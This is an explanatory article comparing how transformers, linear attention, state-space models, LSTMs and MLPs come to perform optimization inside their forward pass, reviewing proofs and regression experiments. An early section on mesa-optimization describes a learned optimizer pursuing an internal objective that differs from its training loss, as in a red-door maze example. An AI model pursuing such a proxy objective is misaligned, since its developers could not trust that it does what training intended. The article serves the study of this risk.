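# Do some neural network architectures learn inner optimization more readily than others?

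## What is being compared

Inner optimization, also called mesa-optimization, is optimization that a trained neural network carries out itself, as opposed to the training that produced the network. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, usually by gradient descent, which moves the weights at each step in the direction that most reduces a measure of error called the loss. After training, the weights stay fixed, and each use of the network is a forward pass, one run from input to output.

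Before training a network, engineers choose its architecture, which determines what operations the layers perform and how information travels from one part of the input to another. The standard choice for language is the transformer, which is built around an operation called attention. Alternatives include recurrent networks, state-space models and plain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). The question is whether the choice of architecture affects how readily training produces a network that optimizes, and which optimization procedure the network learns.

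A network with fixed weights can still learn or optimize through its activations, the intermediate numbers that a forward pass computes afresh for every input. Given a few French words with their English translations and then one more French word, the language model GPT-3 will usually supply the translation. This is in-context learning, which means getting better at a task from examples in the input without any change of weights. The term comes from the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3. As *Nested Learning* (2025) points out, the original definition fits a language model of any architecture, although most later theory has dealt only with transformers.

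In-context learning is an ability that several mechanisms could produce. A network might merely identify which task from its training the examples resemble. Or it might contain an in-context optimizer, a procedure inside the forward pass that fits an internal model to the examples by reducing an error. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) hypothesize a mechanism of the second kind, in which the activations encode a small model and the forward pass updates it as new examples appear.

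### When a network counts as an optimizer

Most of this literature starts from a definition in an AI safety paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of options (outputs, plans, policies or the like) for those that score high on an objective the system represents explicitly. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights for ones with a low loss. So does a chess program that searches through possible moves. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the training procedure is called the base optimizer and the network is called the mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word meant as the opposite of "meta".

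Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, so good results alone do not show that it is one. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but runs no search, because its designer did the searching beforehand. They say that most image classifiers are similar, in that training optimized them but they do not optimize anything themselves. This makes the definition hard to apply, because a researcher has to look inside the network or find indirect signs of what it computes. Hubinger and colleagues also concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists.

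The safety worry is about the mesa-optimizer's objective. Programmers choose the loss but don't specify this objective, and the two need to agree only on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its internal objective might be "reach a door" or "reach something red", and both would do equally well in training. Their examples come mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) stresses that the same thing can happen whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including one that only predicts the next word.

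Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) brought in-context optimizers into this discussion with *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, which described trained transformers that fit a linear model during the forward pass and called them mesa-optimizers. Whether fitting a regression counts as mesa-optimization is disputed, but it is the form of inner optimization that researchers have been able to measure across architectures.

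### Capability and propensity

The claim "architecture A can do in-context learning and architecture B cannot" may have at least three meanings, and papers often shift from one to another.

The claim that an architecture learns inner optimization more readily may be about capability, meaning whether some setting of its weights would make it run an in-context optimizer. Mathematicians settle this by writing down such weights by hand. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a transformer with a constant number of layers can take one step of gradient descent on a regression problem with d input dimensions, if the width of its layers is proportional to d. With a width proportional to d², it can instead update an exact solution to include one more example. They note that their proofs show what is enough to implement "(though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm.

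Capability alone rules out few architectures, because large enough networks of most kinds can approximate almost any function. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) note that general approximation theorems suggest an MLP could learn in context, "though at uncertain cost". Architectures often differ in the resources they need to do this.

Propensity is what an architecture tends to learn in ordinary training, by gradient descent from random weights. Hubinger and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2019 between a model's capacity, the set of algorithms it can express, and the reachability of a given algorithm. Gradient descent reaches an algorithm only if a path of more or less steadily improving networks leads there, and an optimizer may be of little use until most of its parts are in place. The researchers had no experiments comparing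 architectures, but they thought a lookup table that stores a separate answer for every input could never be a mesa-optimizer. They guessed that recurrent networks were more likely candidates than most, because they can express many computations and carry intermediate results from one time step to the next.

*Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest case of capability without propensity. The researchers trained several recurrent networks to reproduce the outputs of a fixed linear attention layer (a simplified form of attention, described below). One layer of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, can do this exactly if its gates are set as the paper describes, but gradient descent did not find that solution. The trained LSTM ended up about as far from the target as the GRU, a related network that cannot express the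 solution. Gradient descent did find the solution in a simpler recurrent network, which is linear apart from multiplications at its input and output. The researchers could delete 86 of that network's 100 hidden neurons without changing its function, leaving 14, exactly the number that their most compact construction requires.

That experiment measures whether training finds one particular mechanism, not whether it finds some way to learn in context. The difference is large. When Zucchet and colleagues gave the same kinds of network a regression task instead, the GRU did best.

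Propensity also comes in degrees, so it matters how often training succeeds and how soon. In *Is Attention Required for ICL?*, Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) trained thirteen architectures on small in-context tasks and reported both the best run of each and the average over many training settings. Some recurrent networks came close to modern designs in their best runs, but these successes were "isolated to a few lucky combinations of hyperparameters", the settings that an experimenter picks before training. These networks therefore look like capable in-context learners if judged by their best runs, but poor ones if judged by their averages. How soon training succeeds can be measured in training steps, in total computation (the measure Tong and Pehlevan use), or by the variety of tasks that the training data must contain before the network stops memorising, and architectures may rank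 differently on each measure.

### The regression test

Most of the comparisons use one small problem, in-context linear regression, which *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) made standard. The experimenter draws a hidden list of numbers w and a series of inputs x₁, x₂ and so on at random, and computes each answer as yᵢ = w·xᵢ by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The network receives the pairs in order, followed by a new x, and must predict its y. Each sequence has a new w, so a network can do well only by extracting the rule from the examples.

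Garg and colleagues used inputs with 20 dimensions and trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on 32 million such sequences. Its error on a normalised scale was 0.02 after 20 examples, which are enough to determine w exactly, and 0.0006 after 40. Memory cannot account for this accuracy, because a network that stored all 32 million rules from training and picked the best match each time would have had an error of around 0.2.

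Regression makes a good test because statisticians know the right answers. Least squares chooses the w that minimises the sum of squared errors on the examples, and where many w fit equally well, the usual convention takes the smallest. With noise-free data like that of Garg and colleagues, no method does better on average. When the answers contain random noise, the yardstick is ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on large weights:

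w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here the rows of X are the example inputs, y lists their answers, and I is the identity matrix. Setting λ to zero gives least squares wherever the inverse exists. If the hidden rules and the noise both follow bell curves, ridge regression with the right λ yields the average of all possible rules, weighted by their probability given the examples, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Ridge regression is then the best possible predictor under squared error, so Tong and Pehlevan report each network's excess error, which is its error minus that of ridge regression.

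A network can also be close to optimal without using the expected algorithm, so researchers compare its answers with those of several known procedures. Akyürek and colleagues do this in two ways. They measure how far the network's predictions differ from those of procedures such as gradient descent, and they give the network many queries after the same examples to work out the w that its answers imply.

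A small example shows how the procedures differ. The hidden rule is w = (2, 1). The examples are x₁ = (1, 0) with y₁ = 2, and x₂ = (1, 1) with y₂ = 3. The query is (0, 1), and the true answer is 1.

Gradient descent, with half the sum of squared errors as the loss, starts from w = (0, 0), where every prediction is zero and the errors are the answers. The downhill direction is the sum of each answer times its input, 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (5, 3). A step of size 0.25 leads to w = (1.25, 0.75), which predicts 0.75 for the query. Least squares solves w₁ = 2 and w₁ + w₂ = 3, recovers w = (2, 1) and predicts 1. The table adds three procedures. Online gradient descent uses each example once, as it arrives.

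| Procedure | Fitted w | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, size 0.25 | (1.25, 0.75) | 0.75 |
| Two gradient steps, size 0.25 | (1.6875, 1) | 1 |
| Online gradient descent, size 0.25 | (1.125, 0.625) | 0.625 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | (1.4, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| Least squares | (2, 1) | 1 |

Two gradient steps happen to give the right answer here, but the rule they fit is wrong. On the query (1, 0), it would predict 1.6875 instead of the correct 2. One correct prediction is therefore weak evidence of which algorithm produced it, so the experiments average over thousands of queries or examine the implied w.

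### The architectures and their basic rules

After the single gradient step described above, the prediction for a query x is the step size times the sum of yᵢ(xᵢ·x) over the examples. Every term multiplies an answer, an example input and the query, all of which come from the input sequence. A network that performs this step must therefore store something about the example pairs until the query arrives, and must multiply input-dependent signals by one another. Ordinary layers only multiply signals by fixed weights. The architectures below differ in what they keep from earlier inputs and in where, if anywhere, they multiply two signals that both depend on the input.

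From here on, xₜ is the token at position t, where a token is one element of the sequence given to the network. In the regression test, a token may hold an input, an answer or both. The formulas leave out scaling factors and other details that do not affect the comparison.

**Softmax attention.** From each token the layer computes three vectors, a query qₜ, a key kₜ and a value vₜ, by multiplying the token by three trained matrices. The output is a weighted average of all values so far:

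uₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ, where aₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ)

The exponential and the division form the softmax, which makes the weights positive and sum to one, and gives the best matches the largest weights. The layer stores every past key and value, so its memory grows with the length of the sequence, and the computation needed to compare all queries with all keys grows with the square of that length. The layer multiplies input-dependent signals twice, first queries by keys and then the resulting weights by values.

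**Linear attention.** If one drops the softmax, the sums can be regrouped so that the layer no longer needs the individual keys and values. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, set out the algebra. What remains is a matrix of fixed size, to which each token adds the product of its value and its key:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, with output uₜ = Wₜqₜ

The layer stores only a matrix. It multiplies each value by its key to write to the matrix, and multiplies the matrix by a query to read from it. With the x's of the worked example as keys and the y's as values, the matrix ends up holding (5, 3), the same sum that the gradient step scaled by 0.25. Irie and Gershman conclude from this equivalence that a memory that grows without limit is no more useful than a fixed-size matrix unless the layer can also select items from it sharply, as softmax does. In practice,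 plain linear attention performs much worse than softmax attention, and newer variants change the update rule to narrow the gap.

**State-space models.** These layers, which engineers borrowed from control theory and signal processing, compress the past into a state hₜ of fixed size by a linear recurrence:

hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ, with output uₜ = Chₜ

In S4, an influential early version, A, B and C are the same at every step, so the recurrence never multiplies two input-dependent signals. Albert Gu and Tri Dao changed this in *Mamba* (2023) by letting the recurrence depend on the current token. The matrices become Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ. *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026) describes them as controlling what the state retains, what the layer writes to it and what it reads out. Both Bₜxₜ and Cₜhₜ are now products of two input-dependent signals. State-space models have since become nearly the same as linear attention.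 In Irie and Gershman's notation, the next version, Mamba-2, follows Wₜ = λₜWₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, which is linear attention with a forgetting factor λₜ.

**LSTM and GRU.** Both are older recurrent networks with gates: signals, usually between 0 and 1, that multiply other signals and so let them through or hold them back. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, give the equations side by side. With ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry and gₜ for the new content that the network computes from the current token and its previous state, they are:

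LSTM: cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ, with output hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

GRU: hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ gₜ

The LSTM keeps a memory vector cₜ and its last output, and has separate gates for forgetting (fₜ), writing (iₜ) and reading (oₜ). All three multiply one input-dependent signal by another. The GRU keeps only the vector hₜ and has no gate for reading. It multiplies the new content gₜ by zₜ, and another gate multiplies the previous state inside gₜ. But zₜ controls both writing and forgetting, so the network cannot write strongly without erasing. That probably explains why Zucchet and colleagues find that even a GRU with several layers cannot multiply keys by values and add up the results, whereas one LSTM layer can.

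**MLP and MLP-Mixer.** An MLP alternates multiplication by fixed weights with a simple nonlinear function σ that acts on each number separately:

u = W₂σ(W₁x)

Here x is the entire sequence laid end to end, so the network has every example in front of it at once and keeps nothing from step to step. It has no operation that multiplies one part of the input by another, and has to approximate such products out of many nonlinear units. The MLP-Mixer, which Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021), in *MLP-Mixer*, designed for images, arranges the input as a table X with one row per token. It applies one MLP down each column, mixing information across tokens, and another along each row, mixing the features of a single token:

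U = X + W₂σ(W₁X), then Y = U + σ(UW₃)W₄

It also keeps the whole input and lacks a direct product of input-dependent signals, except in a normalisation step that rescales vectors by their own spread. Lacking such products can hurt performance. When Zucchet and colleagues replaced the gates of a recurrent network with a small MLP that had the same number of weights, the network became much worse at imitating attention and at in-context regression.

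Few working networks use only one of these types of layer. A transformer alternates attention with MLP blocks. State-space models often have gates between their layers, which let the stack multiply input-dependent signals even where the recurrence in each layer cannot. Zucchet and colleagues show that two such gated recurrent layers, stacked, can reproduce linear attention exactly, but they need on the order of d⁴ weights for inputs of dimension d, compared with 3d² for the attention layer.

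## The view that attention favours gradient descent

The argument for attention is that a linear attention layer already performs the multiplications and sums needed for a gradient step on a regression problem. Training therefore only has to find suitable values for a few matrices, rather than assemble an optimizer from smaller parts. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, grant that many architectures could in principle run any algorithm, but they consider transformers unique in needing only simple weight settings to run gradient-based learning. Von Oswald and colleagues conjecture that transformers trained on sequences learn in context this way, with the forward pass constructing a loss from the examples and performing gradient descent on it.

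### One layer, one step

The construction by von Oswald and colleagues puts each example in a single token (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the query in a token (x, 0), whose last entry is a blank for the answer. It then sets the layer's matrices as follows:

- The key and query matrices keep the input and delete the answer, so kᵢ = xᵢ and qⱼ = xⱼ.
- The value matrix deletes the input and flips the sign of the answer, so vᵢ = (0, −yᵢ).
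- A final projection matrix multiplies the result by a step size η.

As in most transformers, the layer adds its output to the token instead of replacing it. The inputs therefore stay as they were, and the last entry of every token j changes to

yⱼ − η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·xⱼ)

where the sum runs over the examples only. Gradient descent from w = 0 reaches w₁ = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ after one step, so the amount subtracted is exactly w₁·xⱼ, the prediction of the updated model for token j. Each example now holds its remaining error, yⱼ − w₁·xⱼ. The query holds −w₁·x, which is the prediction with its sign reversed, and the output stage flips it back.

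The layer never writes down w₁. It changes the data where ordinary gradient descent would change the model, and this is what makes stacking possible. The next gradient step needs the errors that the first step left behind, and those are now sitting in the tokens. A second layer with the same matrices takes the second step, and K layers take K steps. On the worked example of the previous section, with η = 0.25, the last entries develop like this:

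| Token | Input | At the start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.75 | 0.3125 |
| Second example | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 0.3125 |
| Query | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.75 | −1 |

With the sign reversed, the query's entries are 0.75 and 1, the predictions of one and two gradient steps.

The construction is also much smaller than the one by Akyürek and colleagues, which needs a chain of attention layers and MLPs for a single step of gradient descent. The size matters for propensity because the network has fewer components to learn during training.

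### Whether training finds these weights

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression tasks with ten examples and ten input dimensions, drawing new tasks at every training step. As a control, they used the same layer with its weights set by hand and only the step size tuned. On 10,000 new tasks, they compared the two layers' predictions and their sensitivities, meaning how much each prediction changes when the query changes. For a linear model, the sensitivities are the fitted weight vector w, so comparing them compares the models that the two layers build internally. The two w's pointed in almost exactly the same direction, and the distances between them, and between the predictions, fell close to zero.

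Two different algorithms can still agree on every task of a familiar kind, so the researchers also compared the weights. Multiplying one matrix product in the layer by a constant and dividing the other by it doesn't change the output. After the researchers corrected for this, the trained matrices looked like the handmade ones. Averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer that performed as well as either, which would be surprising if the mechanisms differed. On inputs larger than those in training, the tuned step size is too big, and the loss rose in the same way for the trained layer and for gradient descent. When the researchers applied the trained layer 50 times in a row, with its output scaled by 0.75, its loss kept falling as it does with repeated gradient steps.

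For a single linear layer this is about as good as evidence of a mechanism gets. The results for less idealised networks are messier:

- Some training runs of the single layer made no visible progress for a long time and then improved suddenly. A second head (a parallel copy of the attention operation whose output the layer adds to the first) cured this.
- When training reused a fixed set of tasks, the layer did not match gradient descent with 128 tasks, but matched it almost perfectly with more than 2,048.
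- When inputs and answers came as separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Its first layer had learned to copy each answer into the token of its input. Training failed altogether unless that first layer used softmax.

The last result is a problem for a view that rests on linear attention. The ready-made gradient step is available only after inputs have been paired with their answers, and softmax attention did that pairing.

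Deeper networks did better than the construction predicts. A network that applied one trained layer twice beat two steps of plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues matched it with a variant they call GD++, in which each layer also changes the inputs, replacing xⱼ with (I − γXXᵀ)xⱼ, where the columns of X are the inputs and γ is one extra tuned number. This shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most. Plain gradient descent has to keep its step small enough for the steepest direction, so it progresses slowly along the flat ones. GD++ makes the steepness more even. Five layers with separate weights also behaved like GD++, provided each layer had its own step size and γ. The test of averaging the weights failed for this network, so the evidence that it implements GD++ comes from its behaviour.

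### Why a single linear layer learns a gradient step

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, explain the single-layer result. They assume that inputs and hidden rules are drawn from a standard normal distribution, with random noise in the answers, and prove that the weights with the lowest training loss make the layer take one gradient step, with a step size they calculate. They first show that the loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the w that the layer implies and the ridge regression solution. Computing that solution requires inverting a matrix computed from the examples, but one linear attention layer can only multiply and add, so the closest it can get is η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

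A minimum of the loss matters only if training reaches it. Mahankali and colleagues note that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett independently proved that training does reach it for a single linear layer trained with infinitely small gradient steps.

Mahankali and colleagues' most telling result concerns data that no linear rule fits. Even when a random neural network generates the answers, the optimal linear attention layer still takes one gradient step on linear regression. They attribute this to the architecture, which keeps the layer from exploiting anything more complicated. This strongly supports the claim that architecture decides the procedure, but it also makes the discovery of gradient descent less impressive, because a layer this restricted can hardly do anything else that is useful. The proof covers only linear attention, so it leaves open whether a recurrent network would find something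 equally good.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, treat inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. The best single layer then takes a preconditioned step, one that multiplies the gradient by a matrix so that different directions get different step sizes. With n examples, and with λᵢ for the variance of the inputs along direction i, the optimal step size along that direction is

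1 / ( ((n+1)/n) λᵢ + (1/n) Σₖ λₖ )

For 20 examples in five dimensions, with variances of 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, the step size is about 0.8 along the first three directions and about 4.3 along the last, where the loss is flattest. With unlimited examples, it would be 16 times as large along the last direction as along the first. The second term in the denominator reduces the step sizes when there are few examples, much as the penalty does in ridge regression.

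The layer learns these step sizes from the training distribution and stores them in its weights. The procedure therefore relies partly on memory, because the way the layer fits w to the current examples reflects the inputs it was trained on. Newton's method would compute the correction from the current examples alone.

Ahn and colleagues also prove that L linear attention layers can take L preconditioned steps, each with its own matrix. It is harder to show that training finds weights that do this. For deep stacks, they prove only that such weights come arbitrarily close to critical points, where the loss has no slope and training could stop, and they show that the loss can have several such points. But when they trained three-layer networks on five-dimensional inputs with the variances above, the loss fell almost to zero. The learned matrices approached the predicted preconditioner in every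 layer and did not get closer to those of plain gradient descent. These networks were restricted to weights that leave the inputs unchanged. When the researchers relaxed that restriction, the networks learned a preconditioned form of GD++, with small steps in the early layers and larger ones later. Other researchers argue that deep transformers use still faster methods, such as Newton's.

Inferring how many steps of gradient descent a network performs from its error alone is risky. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), a trained linear attention network fits lines with an average squared error of 0.000058, about the same as four steps of gradient descent. But by the known construction, that network seems too small to perform four steps.

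### Putting the softmax back

Working language models mostly use softmax attention, and a softmax layer is not naturally a gradient step. With inputs as keys and queries and answers as values, one head predicts

ŷ(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ exp(β xᵢ·x) / Σⱼ exp(β xⱼ·x)

where the trained number β sets how sharply the head favours the best matches. Statisticians know this weighted average as kernel regression, or kernel smoothing. The kernel is the function that measures how closely each example resembles the query. There is no linear model anywhere in it. In the worked example with β = 1, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73 and the prediction is 2.73, although the true answer is 1. No such average of 2 and 3 can ever reach 1.

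Von Oswald and colleagues found accordingly that one softmax head cannot match a gradient step. Two heads came much closer, for a reason that a little algebra makes clear. When β is small, exp(z) is nearly 1 + z, and the weight on example i is roughly

(1/n)(1 + β(xᵢ − x̄)·x)

where x̄ is the average input. A second head with −β in place of β has the same constant part and the opposite linear part. Subtracting one head from the other removes the constant and leaves (2β/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)·x, which is a gradient step on centred inputs.

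He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, show that this trick emerges from training. They trained single softmax layers from random weights, and the heads consistently split into a positive and a negative group, with β nearly equal in size across heads and output weights that summed to about zero. The result approximates what they call debiased gradient descent, and they prove that it is nearly the best possible predictor, up to a constant factor. A layer with only one head learns kernel regression and does worse. When inputs vary more in some directions than others, the multi-head layer learns a preconditioned step, as linear attention does.

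So the single-layer results carry over to softmax attention with at least two heads, because training pushes the softmax into a range where it is almost linear. Even in that range, softmax handles longer sequences better, because it averages over the examples while linear attention adds them up. He and colleagues could therefore use the trained layer on sequences longer than those in training. Linear attention needs an explicit correction for length and performs poorly without the right one.

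If the hidden rule is not linear, the network has good reason to use the softmax as a real nonlinearity. Cheng and colleagues describe what a stack of such layers can do as functional gradient descent, which improves a whole function f instead of a list of weights w:

f_new(x) = f(x) + r Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) K(x, xᵢ)

Each layer uses the remaining error on every example to correct the function around that example, by an amount that depends on the kernel K and the step size r. With K(x, xᵢ) = x·xᵢ, this is the gradient descent of the linear construction. With an exponential kernel, it is attention with exponential weights, and softmax attention differs only in dividing the correction by the sum of those weights. In this view, kernel regression is the first step of an iterative procedure. Von Oswald and colleagues had similarly pointed out that the view of attention as kernel smoothing comes from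 considering one layer at a time.

The choice of kernel amounts to an assumption about the data. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the attention nonlinearity matches the kernel that generated the data, a deep enough stack can reach the best possible prediction. They trained small transformers with linear, ReLU (which sets negative scores to zero), exponential and softmax attention on three kinds of data. Among the nonlinearities other than softmax, the one that matched the data's kernel gave the lowest error. On data from the exponential kernel, softmax beat exponential attention when there were few layers and many examples, but lost when there were few examples and at least five layers. The researchers suspect that softmax runs an algorithm that makes more progress per layer but uses the examples less well. If so, the choice between softmax and linear attention affects which optimizer a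 network can implement more than whether it can implement one.

For classification, the published results mostly concern what transformers can do. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) contains a construction in which softmax layers run kernel gradient descent with a step size that adapts to the data. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that L softmax layers can take exactly L steps of gradient descent with rescaled gradients.

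### From regression to next-token prediction

All the networks discussed so far were trained directly on regression, so their training rewarded in-context learning. Language models are trained only to predict the next token. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) propose that this training is enough to produce a gradient-based optimizer in the forward pass, which fits a small model to the sequence so far and uses it to predict what follows.

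They tested this on sequences of vectors in which a hidden matrix W turns each vector into the next, with some noise. Every sequence had a new W, so memorising could not work. The internal loss they had in mind is the error of a matrix Φ on all the transitions so far:

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ‖²

This is regression again, with each vector as an input and its successor as the target. The network first has to bring neighbouring vectors together in one token. A linear attention layer can then take a gradient step at every position at once. Stacking such layers works less well than before, because each token can attend only to earlier ones, and the errors stored in early tokens come from models fitted to very little data. The researchers therefore propose that the early layers instead gradually multiply the current vector by an approximate inverse, (SSᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹, where S holds the past vectors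 and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large Φ. A single gradient step at the end then gives the ridge regression solution.

The trained networks fit this account to varying degrees. A single linear attention layer learned the one-step solution almost exactly. In a six-layer linear network, the researchers could replace the 3,200 weights of each head with 16 numbers and lose almost nothing, so training had clearly found a very regular solution. But they admit that the resulting formula is hard to read as an optimizer. For deeper networks they used probes, which are simple linear models trained to recover some quantity from a network's activations. They probed for the next vector, which should become easier to recover as the optimization proceeds, and for the current vector multiplied by the inverse, which only this algorithm needs to compute. Both became easier to recover with each layer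 and with longer sequences.

Standard transformers, with softmax and MLPs, gave similar results. After the first layer, a probe could recover the previous vector almost perfectly, as the pairing step requires. When the network could observe only part of the system's state, so that one past vector was not enough, the probe could recover the last four vectors. From the second layer on, replacing a softmax layer with a linear one trained to imitate it hardly affected the predictions, provided the vectors had enough dimensions. The replacement failed in the first layer, which makes sense if that layer uses softmax for copying.

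A well-known rival explanation is the induction head, a circuit of two attention layers that finds earlier tokens similar to the current one and predicts whatever came after them. Its first layer does the same pairing, but its second layer is kernel regression with a sharp softmax. Kernel regression gets worse quickly as the number of dimensions grows, while the error of regularised least squares barely changes if the number of examples grows in proportion. A second layer that works equally well without its softmax is therefore hard to explain as part of an induction head.

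Probes can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. The error curves are better evidence. Transformers with three and seven layers improved over the course of a sequence almost exactly as three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm did, respectively. The researchers had tuned that algorithm for accuracy, not for similarity to the network.

The account also explains why these networks' predictions can get worse for a while before they improve. This happened when the researchers gave them ordinary regression examples in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, and it sometimes happens in large language models too. A network that pairs every token with its successor will also pair y₁ with the unrelated x₂, and least squares fitted to the same pairs goes wrong in the same way. But von Oswald and colleagues describe their sequences as far from language, since they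 consist of continuous numbers and lack its deep hierarchical structure.

### A condition on the data

In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) show how much of this follows from attention and how much from convenient data in the simplest case, one linear attention layer trained on next-token prediction. Their sequences follow xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ without noise, and W only rotates each coordinate in the complex plane, so its magnitude stays constant. They also assume that training starts from weights with a simple diagonal pattern.

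They first prove that training converges to the one-step solution von Oswald and colleagues had written down by hand, provided that particular averages of products of the starting vector x₁'s coordinates are zero. Independent coordinates centred on zero, such as those drawn from a bell curve, meet this condition. This was the first proof that next-token training arrives at an in-context optimizer of this kind.

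The learned optimizer can be poor. With starting vectors drawn from a bell curve, its predictions average a fifth of the true value, however long the sequence, because the layer uses a single step size for all sequences. After a long sequence, its prediction for a coordinate is the true value times the step size times the squared magnitude of that coordinate. The ideal step size would be one divided by that square, which differs from sequence to sequence, so training produces a compromise that avoids overshooting on large coordinates. With variance σ², the compromise is 1/(5σ²), the ratio of the bell curve's fourth moment, 3σ⁴, to its sixth, 15σ⁶. If every starting vector has a single nonzero entry of fixed size, one step size works for every sequence and the predictions become exact. Zheng and colleagues expect deeper networks to overcome this weakness, and the multi-layer experiments of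 von Oswald and colleagues support this.

The view faces a more serious problem when the condition fails. Zheng and colleagues study sequences that always start from a vector of ones, and prove that training then does not end at plain gradient descent. At the one-step solution, the loss still has a slope along weights that must stay at zero for plain gradient descent, so training moves away from that solution. Training reaches it only if the experimenter stops those weights from changing. The researchers could not prove where unrestricted training ends up. In their simulations it led to dense matrices with strong diagonals, which they interpret as a kind of preconditioned gradient descent, similar to what Ahn and colleagues found for regression. Starting from random weights instead of the diagonal pattern also changed the result, giving each dimension its own step size.

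## The view that attention is not required

Researchers who work on other architectures mostly accept the results on attention but doubt that attention is what matters, and point instead to the training task. If every sequence poses a new problem of the same kind, training rewards any network that can solve the problem from the examples, and many kinds of network can. LSTMs did so in 2001, and linear recurrent networks, Mamba and even plain MLPs have since passed versions of the regression test. Few dispute that these networks learn in context, but the evidence that they do it with an in-context optimizer ranges from a proof for a simplified Mamba layer to almost nothing for MLPs.

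### LSTMs before transformers

In 2001, sixteen years before the first transformer, Hochreiter and colleagues trained recurrent networks to learn from examples. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) describe the method, which is very close to the regression test, in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. At each step, the network receives an input x and the correct answer to the previous x. Every training episode uses a new function from the same family. Training gradually tunes the network to what these functions have in common, and afterwards the network improves at a new function without changing its weights. One LSTM from this line of work could fit any two-dimensional quadratic function from a given set after 30 examples.

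Wang and colleagues applied the method to reinforcement learning. In their simplest experiment, an LSTM with 48 hidden units chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payout probabilities. Its inputs were its last choice, the resulting reward and the trial number. Both probabilities changed after every 100 trials, so a good player had to try both machines early and then settle on the better one. After 20,000 training episodes, the researchers froze the weights and tested the LSTM on 300 new episodes. It lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms for this problem, but more than Gittins indices, the optimal method. Without the reward as an input, the LSTM did no better than chance, so it must have been learning from the rewards within each episode. The published results average the best 5 of 100 random hyperparameter settings, so they are better evidence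 of what an LSTM can learn than of how reliably it learns.

Wang and colleagues concluded that the trained LSTM runs a second reinforcement learning procedure in its activations, which may differ greatly from the procedure that trained the network. Duan, Schulman and Chen (2016) took the same view that month in *RL²*. They described the weights as encoding a fast learning algorithm and the activations as holding its current state.

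However, good results on new tasks do not prove this. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) compares an LSTM agent of this kind with an agent that cannot implement a learning algorithm. The two had similar learning curves and ended up behaving alike. Both searched for a goal in the first episode and went straight to it in the second. The paper concludes that the LSTM's activations represent a belief about which task the agent is facing. That would be task identification, which does not involve fitting a model by reducing an error. The same doubt applies to the slot machines, because the best strategy there depends only on how many times each machine has paid out and how many times it has not.

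### Gates that do the work of attention

Researchers know much more about what happens inside linear recurrent networks, because these are simple enough to take apart. Zucchet and colleagues study a layer with the update

hₜ = λ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + g_in(xₜ), with output uₜ = D g_out(hₜ)

Here λ is a trained list of numbers that doesn't depend on the input, and D is a trained matrix. Each gate g computes two linear functions of its input and multiplies them entry by entry. The layer can reproduce linear attention exactly, in three stages:

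- The input gate multiplies every entry of the value by every entry of the key. It also passes on the query, by multiplying it by one.
- The neurons that receive the products have λ = 1, so they add up everything that arrives. The neurons that receive the query have λ = 0, so they keep only the newest one.
- The output gate multiplies each stored sum by the matching entry of the query, and D adds up the results.

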